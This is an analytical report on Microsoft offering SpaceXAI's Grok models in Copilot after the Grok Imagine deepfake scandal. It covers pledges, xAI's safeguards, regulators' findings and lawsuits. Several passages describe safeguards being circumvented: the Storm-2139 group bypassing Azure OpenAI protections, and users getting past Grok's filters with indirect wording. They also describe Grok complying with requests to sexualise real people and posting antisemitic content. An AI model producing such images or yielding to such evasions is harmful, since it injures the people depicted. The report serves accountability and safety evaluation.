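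Of all Microsoft's written promises, this one comes closest to forbidding a deal with Grok's maker. Microsoft complies with it because the Grok models it is known to offer produce only text. The pledge covers what a hosted model can generate, so the pictures a different SpaceXAI model makes on X do not put the text model in Microsoft's catalogue in breach.

It is also unclear whether the word "host" in the pledge covers Grok in Copilot. Microsoft lists Grok 4.3 as hosted on Azure, so the pledge covers that model. But it has not disclosed where the Copilot version runs, and if SpaceXAI runs it, Microsoft could argue that it isn't the host. That would be a poor defence, since the pledge exists to keep dangerous models away from users, who can't tell whose servers are involved. If Microsoft added Grok Imagine to Copilot, it would need good evidence that the tool no longer produced nonconsensual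 sexual images.

Microsoft's promises about adults are narrower. In September 2024, Microsoft and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on image-based sexual abuse. They agreed to test their models repeatedly during development to guard against such images, and to remove nude images from training data when appropriate. Both promises concern models that the companies develop, with no mention of buying a model from someone else.

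That same month, Microsoft announced that its search engine, Bing, was working with StopNCII, a service for adults whose intimate images have been shared without consent. A victim uses it to create a digital fingerprint of a picture without uploading the picture, and Bing can then remove matching images from its results. Microsoft has also worked with the charity Childnet on teaching materials about AI-enabled intimate image abuse, according to the transparency report. These efforts help people harmed by tools that Microsoft didn't make, so a critic might find it inconsistent for Microsoft to bring customers to a company whose product was used for this abuse on a huge scale.

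It would be wrong, though, to read a promise about suppliers into a project about search results.

### The lawsuit over stolen access

Microsoft has also gone to court over sexual images made with its own services. In December 2024 it sued a group it later called Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that members used customers' exposed credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, altered what the service would do, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited material. The resulting material included nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft publicly named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

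The Grok deal contrasts uncomfortably with Microsoft's lawsuit. The people Microsoft sued had to break into a service and get around its safeguards to make such images. Nineteen months after naming the four men, Microsoft made Grok's developer a subprocessor, though the developer's own service had produced sexualised images of real people when users posted a short public reply.

However, the lawsuit depended on unauthorised access to Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft had no similar claim against SpaceXAI. The case is good evidence that Microsoft regards AI-generated intimate images as a serious harm, but weaker evidence that it promised to avoid suppliers linked to them.

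### Suleyman's statement on erotic chatbots

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, discussed AI products that offer "simulated erotica" at a conference in California on 23 October 2025. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*. He called the move toward sexual chatbots "very dangerous" and said companies should make conscious decisions to avoid it.

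Grok's maker was one of the obvious targets of Suleyman's remarks. Earlier that year, Musk had said that paying users could have Grok appear as a companion, such as an anime-style young woman. A week before Suleyman spoke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults.

Critics could understandably hold these words against Microsoft. Less than eleven months later, the company added a supplier to its best-known office software that was making the kind of product Suleyman had warned about. By then, Microsoft had also published its own findings that Grok's text models carried a higher risk of sexual content. If Grok wrote erotica for an employee inside Word, Microsoft would in a sense be providing the service Suleyman had ruled out.

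But Suleyman was talking about what Microsoft itself would build. He also said, "Other companies will build that," which suggests that he expected such products to exist and was explaining why Microsoft would stay out. Microsoft kept OpenAI as a supplier after Altman's announcement, so it evidently never took the statement to rule out doing business with companies that offer erotica. Anyone who thinks the statement should have ruled that out would also have to object to GPT in Copilot.

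Suleyman's statement also concerned erotic companions that adults choose to chat with, which is a different harm from altering women's photos without their consent, as Grok did. The statement makes Microsoft look inconsistent about sexual AI in general, but it contains no promise about nonconsensual images.

### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

In September 2026, the month Grok joined Copilot, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

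The code has almost no bearing on the deal, although the timing invites a comparison. Microsoft wrote the code for its own models, and Grok isn't one of them. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It could put similar principles into Copilot's system prompt, but that would be a separate decision, and rules about accepting shutdown would do little to help women whose photos are altered.

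### How Microsoft handled Grok 4 in 2025

Microsoft's past behaviour may be a better guide than its written rules, because it once slowed a Grok release after a scandal. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Over that weekend xAI changed the chatbot's public system prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, as the fact-checking site PolitiFact recounted. The timing makes the new instructions a likely cause, although PolitiFact also pointed to Grok's training material.

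xAI replaced that version with Grok 4 on 9 July. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so without a system card, the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish with a major model. xAI said it had tested Grok 4 internally but gave no details. Microsoft was therefore considering a new model from a company in the middle of a scandal, with little public evidence that the model was safe.

Before Grok 4, Microsoft had added new models quickly. Tom Warren's column in The Verge, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, described how Nadella had pushed engineers to get the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 onto Azure unusually fast, and then to have Grok 3 ready for the Build conference in May. Microsoft also usually released OpenAI's new models at the same time as OpenAI did. Grok 4, by contrast, went through a month of red-teaming and a private preview.

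Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported the wider release, which came in September, at least seven weeks after xAI's own launch. In its announcement, Microsoft said the two companies had worked closely over the previous month to "enhance responsible design". It warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and promised to keep hardening it and to disclose new safety scores.

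After Grok 4's predecessor praised Hitler, Microsoft looked harder at Grok 4 instead of assuming that a new version settled the matter. Critics can argue that the same approach in 2026 would make the image scandal a reason for extra checks on any new Grok model, even one that only writes text.

The precedent is less helpful to anyone who wanted Microsoft to refuse Grok altogether, because Microsoft sold Grok 4 after testing it, despite rating it "less aligned". The two scandals also differ in a way that favours Microsoft, since the July 2025 scandal was about Grok's text, which Microsoft planned to sell, while the later one was about images.

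### No public pause after January 2026

Microsoft does not appear to have announced any pause or special review of Grok after the image scandal. Its releases continued:

- On 19 February, Grok 4.1 Fast became available in Copilot Studio, according to the notice reproduced by PupuWeb. That was 36 days after X said Grok's account would stop putting real people in revealing clothing, and 24 days after the European Commission opened its investigation.
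- On 27 February, Moneypenny announced that Grok 4 had moved from preview to general availability on Microsoft's developer platform, and that Grok 4.1 Fast was joining it.
- In April, Microsoft added Grok 4.20 to the platform as a public preview.
- Grok 4.6 followed before the Office release, as xAI's *Grok 4.6 is now available via Microsoft Foundry* announced.

The February releases came with limits, such as the text-only rule in Copilot Studio and the warning to developers about explicit content. But Microsoft had attached much the same warning to Grok 4 in September 2025, before the image scandal, so the warning doesn't show that the company viewed Grok differently afterwards.

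Microsoft may have reviewed the model privately. xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast in November 2025, about three months before Microsoft offered it, which would have left plenty of time for extra testing. The public learned about the 2025 slowdown mainly because people familiar with Microsoft's plans talked to Warren, so a similar review in early 2026 could have gone unreported.

No known rule required Microsoft to announce a review of Grok, and no evidence suggests that it skipped its usual evaluations. The remaining complaint is that Microsoft was inconsistent. It held back the next Grok model for weeks after Grok generated praise for Hitler. But after Grok generated images undressing women and children, Microsoft released the next model in a new product within weeks, and gave customers no public explanation of why the second scandal called for less caution.

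## Whether Grok's maker had fixed the problem

By September 2026, xAI had made it harder to use Grok to undress people in images, but it had not publicly shown that its new safeguards worked reliably. Microsoft's defenders can answer the charge that it rewarded a negligent supplier by arguing that the supplier had already improved. Only evidence available by 12 September bears on what Microsoft could have known when it announced the deal, which excludes the state lawsuits filed in November, though they may reveal more about SpaceXAI.

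### The safeguards xAI added

The fullest account of the changes is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the two companies had broken Canada's privacy law for businesses. X and xAI told the office that they had made these changes:

- 8 January: xAI stopped Grok's account on X from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people.
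- 14 January: xAI extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the Grok chatbot inside X and to the separate Grok app and website.
- 16 and 22 January: X issued stricter internal guidelines on unwanted sexual content.
- By June: xAI improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors. It also closed the Imagine section of the app and website to people who did not pay.

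xAI was also testing a system that would consider the context of a request, which might catch users who avoid obvious words.

X's public announcement in January was narrower than what xAI told the Canadians. The ban on editing real people into revealing clothing applied everywhere, but Grok would refuse to generate new pictures of real people in bikinis only where such pictures were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The American campaign group NCOSE objected in *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* that the location-based limits did not apply in the standalone app. xAI may have extended some filters to the app that day, as it told the Canadians, but made them too weak to stop the abuse.

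xAI also gave itself a difficult filtering job. Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). A tool that bans all nudity only has to recognise nudity. Grok has to work out whether the person is real, even if the user describes a celebrity without naming her.

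### Tests of the new limits

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported in early 2026 that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests, but that users could still get around the restrictions with creative wording. In early February, Reuters found that users could still get deepfake nudes from Grok, according to the trade publication Social Media Today.

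The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Reuters found Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The article appeared in October and does not date the finding, which probably comes from the February tests. The finding is damaging because a filter normally can't tell from a photo whether someone agreed to an edit, but here users had told Grok that the people pictured hadn't.

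In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok's website. Social Media Today reported that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, including some made without the subject's consent, and that users had recently shared some of the links on X. The women shown included celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to InternetUA. Some of the material was stylised, and some looked photorealistic. One example involved Ashley St. Clair, who was already suing xAI.

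After WIRED contacted the company, some of the material became unavailable and X removed some posts for breaking its rules. IBTimes UK goes further and reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. xAI had told the Canadian commissioner's office that it now searched social media sites for content that might break its rules, yet WIRED found this material on xAI's own website.

WIRED's counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because the reporters looked only at links that users had made public, and "dozens" out of "hundreds" could mean a few per cent or a much larger share. It is also unclear how many of the images were made after January, but InternetUA reports that users had learned to get around the existing restrictions by describing what they wanted indirectly, which suggests that at least some were new.

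### The Canadian findings

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his final report on 11 June. The companies had received and disputed a preliminary version earlier. InternetUA mistakenly called the published findings preliminary.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and that no reasonable person would consider this use appropriate. The office acknowledged the new safeguards but considered the matter unresolved because the companies had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". It relied on the companies' submissions and public sources, described no tests of its own, and did not find that the June safeguards had failed.

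X and xAI gave only weak evidence that they had fixed the problem. In March, X said that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't say how many there had been. When the office asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had produced, X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the deepfakes produced through the app and website. Without that count, xAI would struggle to know how much its safeguards had helped.

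The report also describes poor preparation. X had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, an image model that xAI replaced in July 2025, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI's assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. These failures predated the scandal, but X's March update is more recent evidence of its attitude. In it, X claimed the incident showed that its response procedure was effective. The commissioner's office disagreed, because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce their main technical measures.

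The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying a suspension was not warranted, but agreed to yearly independent third-party audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner cannot enforce these promises because Canadian law gives him no power to issue orders, as his office explained in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

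The companies had also promised an update on some of this work within three months of receiving the report. The update was due around 11 September, the day before Microsoft's announcement. Neither the update nor an independent audit appears to be public. Microsoft could have asked SpaceXAI for both, but it has not said whether it did.

### The argument that the user is the offender

xAI's main defence is that the people who misuse Grok are responsible for what they make. It told the Canadian commissioner's office that when someone enters a prompt, that user, and not xAI, is using the pictured person's information.

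In July, xAI took this argument to court. It sued one of its own users in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of other people without their consent. His alleged victims were suing xAI, and the company wanted him to cover the cost under a clause in its terms of service. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, quotes the complaint's figures for 2026:

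- 52,222 suspended accounts
- 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States
- at least 244 arrests resulting from those reports

This defence deserves some weight. Making sexual images of children is a serious crime, and some of the arrests followed reports from X. The company's rules forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". Some users also deliberately evaded the filters. X and xAI told the Canadians that people had used innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to get explicit pictures. But evasion can't explain the whole scandal, since Grok had also complied with many plainly worded requests.

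The enforcement figures are also a poor measure of the safeguards. xAI might make tens of thousands of reports because it catches most abusers or because very many people abuse Grok. The total also does not measure how often Grok refuses a request.

The quality of the reports is also disputed. NCMEC has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Her November article does not date NCMEC's statement, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could have seen it before the deal.

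In a lawsuit, one victim from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo taken when she was 11. She alleges that xAI included only the original photo in its report to NCMEC, and that it did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address information that would have helped identify him.

The Canadian office rejected the idea that only users are responsible, because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the findings as a warning that AI developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse. This seems right, because a user can be guilty of a crime while the company is still at fault for making that crime far too easy.

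### Other warning signs before the deal

In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them connected with Grok, according to InternetUA. Grok's share of that sum is not known. The reserve suggests that SpaceX expected the disputes to be expensive, but it isn't an admission of liability.

InternetUA also reported in June that xAI had recently dismissed an engineer who had repeatedly raised concerns about AI safety and Grok's risks. InternetUA does not specify whether the concerns involved sexual images, and the order of events does not establish that xAI dismissed the engineer for raising them. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about the image safeguards, but a customer assessing xAI's attitude to safety would have had good reason to ask about it.

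In the summer, Minnesota became the first state to enforce a ban on AI "nudification" technology. Days before the law took effect, Musk's AI company made an emergency request to block it, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal judge refused, and the law took effect while the case continued, according to TechRadar's *Minnesota showed why Harry and Meghan are right about Grok*, an August opinion piece. The refusal did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

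Critics could reasonably ask why a company that forbids users to undress real people in images wanted to block a law against tools that do it. The company may have wanted to avoid liability each time its filters failed. It could also have objected to the law's wording without supporting the conduct the law bans. But if it feared liability for occasional failures, it can't have believed it had completely solved the problem.

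By 12 September, it was public knowledge that a national regulator considered the matter unresolved. Microsoft may have had better evidence in private, such as SpaceXAI's own test results. It could also argue that it didn't need such evidence because it was buying a text model, but that wouldn't show that SpaceXAI had reformed.

### The investigations since January

Ofcom's investigation in Britain was still open when Microsoft announced the deal. Ofcom decided in February that xAI fell outside its powers, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, so its case covers only X. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has been running a parallel investigation that includes xAI, according to MLex's *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok*.

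Ofcom also announced that it would conduct its own audit of X and of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices its researchers controlled. The results could be more informative than anything the companies have published, but Ofcom does not appear to have released them.

On 14 October, a month after the deal, Ofcom set aside part of its case against X without making a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found a flaw that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography on X, and that X had fixed it. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

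Ofcom is still examining whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that Ofcom had needed its investigation to learn how the abuse worked. "What did Grok actually do with nudification?" he asked, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026). Since even a regulator with legal powers had to investigate to find this out, Microsoft could hardly have settled the question from press coverage and would have had to ask SpaceXAI for technical details and test results.

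The European Commission said in January that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). No decision appears to be public.

The outcome of the California attorney general's investigation is also unclear. On 23 November, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the two lawsuits as the first by any state against SpaceX. So California had apparently not sued the company by then, though it still may.

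### The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits

Oregon and Virginia announced their lawsuits on 23 November, more than two months after the Copilot release. Both states rely on consumer protection law, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026). Much of the argument is therefore likely to concern what the companies told the public about Grok's safety and what they knew at the time.

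Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features, failed to disclose known risks and engaged in "unconscionable" practices (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). He also claims that they "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place".

Virginia's complaint similarly alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make nonconsensual explicit deepfakes, according to Harrison Dupré. The states allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. If they can prove this, a customer would have less reason to trust the company to fix the problem without outside pressure than if it had merely been careless.

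These remain allegations, and the xAI risk assessment that the Canadians described suggests otherwise, because it rated sexualised deepfakes a low risk. A company that underestimated a danger may have been negligent without wanting the harm. But a privacy assessment may not reflect what executives thought about growth, and internal messages would be much better evidence. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes the states' case as one about how the companies built and rolled out Grok. That history is relevant to SpaceXAI's character, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked in September 2026.

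The company replied that "protecting children is non-negotiable". Its spokesperson told Silverman that the offenders had deliberately violated its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when people misused Grok Imagine and that it keeps testing and adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. It said those protections were "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people".

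Continual testing is the right approach because users keep finding new wordings. But the statement describes what the safeguards are meant to do and includes no success rate. The claim of responding promptly also conflicts with the Canadian office's finding that more than ten days was too slow. "Explicit" may also cover less than critics care about, because many of the pictures that began the scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear.

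### Lawsuits by victims

Several victims besides St. Clair have taken xAI to court. Harrison Dupré reports that three teenagers in Tennessee sued over illegal sexual images, including some that abusers allegedly made from one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photos. Jess Asato's British case is also pending.

Another woman's account reached a wider audience in November, two months after the deal. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026), a Polish article based on a Bloomberg feature, describes an 18-year-old who learned of the abuse from an investigator. A friend's adult brother had allegedly used Grok on a school graduation photo taken when she was 14. She joined a lawsuit against xAI in which the plaintiffs argue that nobody can determine how many people now have the images, a problem that even a perfect filter introduced later would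 not solve.

No court appears to have decided whether Grok's maker is liable for the images, and no settlement or fine over them appears to have become public by early December 2026. Some victims may have settled confidentially.

### What a convincing test would involve

An independent test would have to measure how often Grok produces a forbidden image when someone tries to get one. Testers could submit the same requests, using photos of consenting adults, through Grok's X account, the chatbot inside X, and the separate app and website. They would need to disguise some requests, because journalists found that filters could stop plain requests and miss disguised ones. The test should cover men as well as women, and video as well as still pictures. Testers should also repeat it after major updates, since a new image model could undo earlier improvements.

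If Grok refused all 300 requests in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one image. Even a very high refusal rate may therefore offer little protection against a persistent abuser, unless the system also detects repeated attempts and suspends the account.

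Safeguards against sexual images of children are harder to test because a successful attack could create illegal material. Only people with legal authorisation should run these tests, and they may have to test the filters separately from the image generator.

A good audit would also measure how quickly the company removes images that get through and how often the filters block harmless requests. The audits promised to the Canadian commissioner could provide some of this information, because the companies agreed to include statistics on how well the safeguards work. Outsiders could judge the results only if the companies published the number and type of requests as well as the percentage refused.

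### Whether any complaint names Microsoft

No regulator or plaintiff appears to have named Microsoft over Grok's sexual images. Oregon is suing four of Musk's companies, according to Silverman. The Canadian report covers only X and xAI, and Ofcom's case covers only the company that provides X. These cases do not appear to target Apple or Google either.

Microsoft's absence from the lawsuits is unsurprising, because they concern images made with Grok's own tools, which Microsoft is not known to have offered. It is good evidence that nobody has formally blamed Microsoft for the abuse, but it does little to settle whether Microsoft should have asked SpaceXAI for proof of better safeguards before adding Grok to Copilot.
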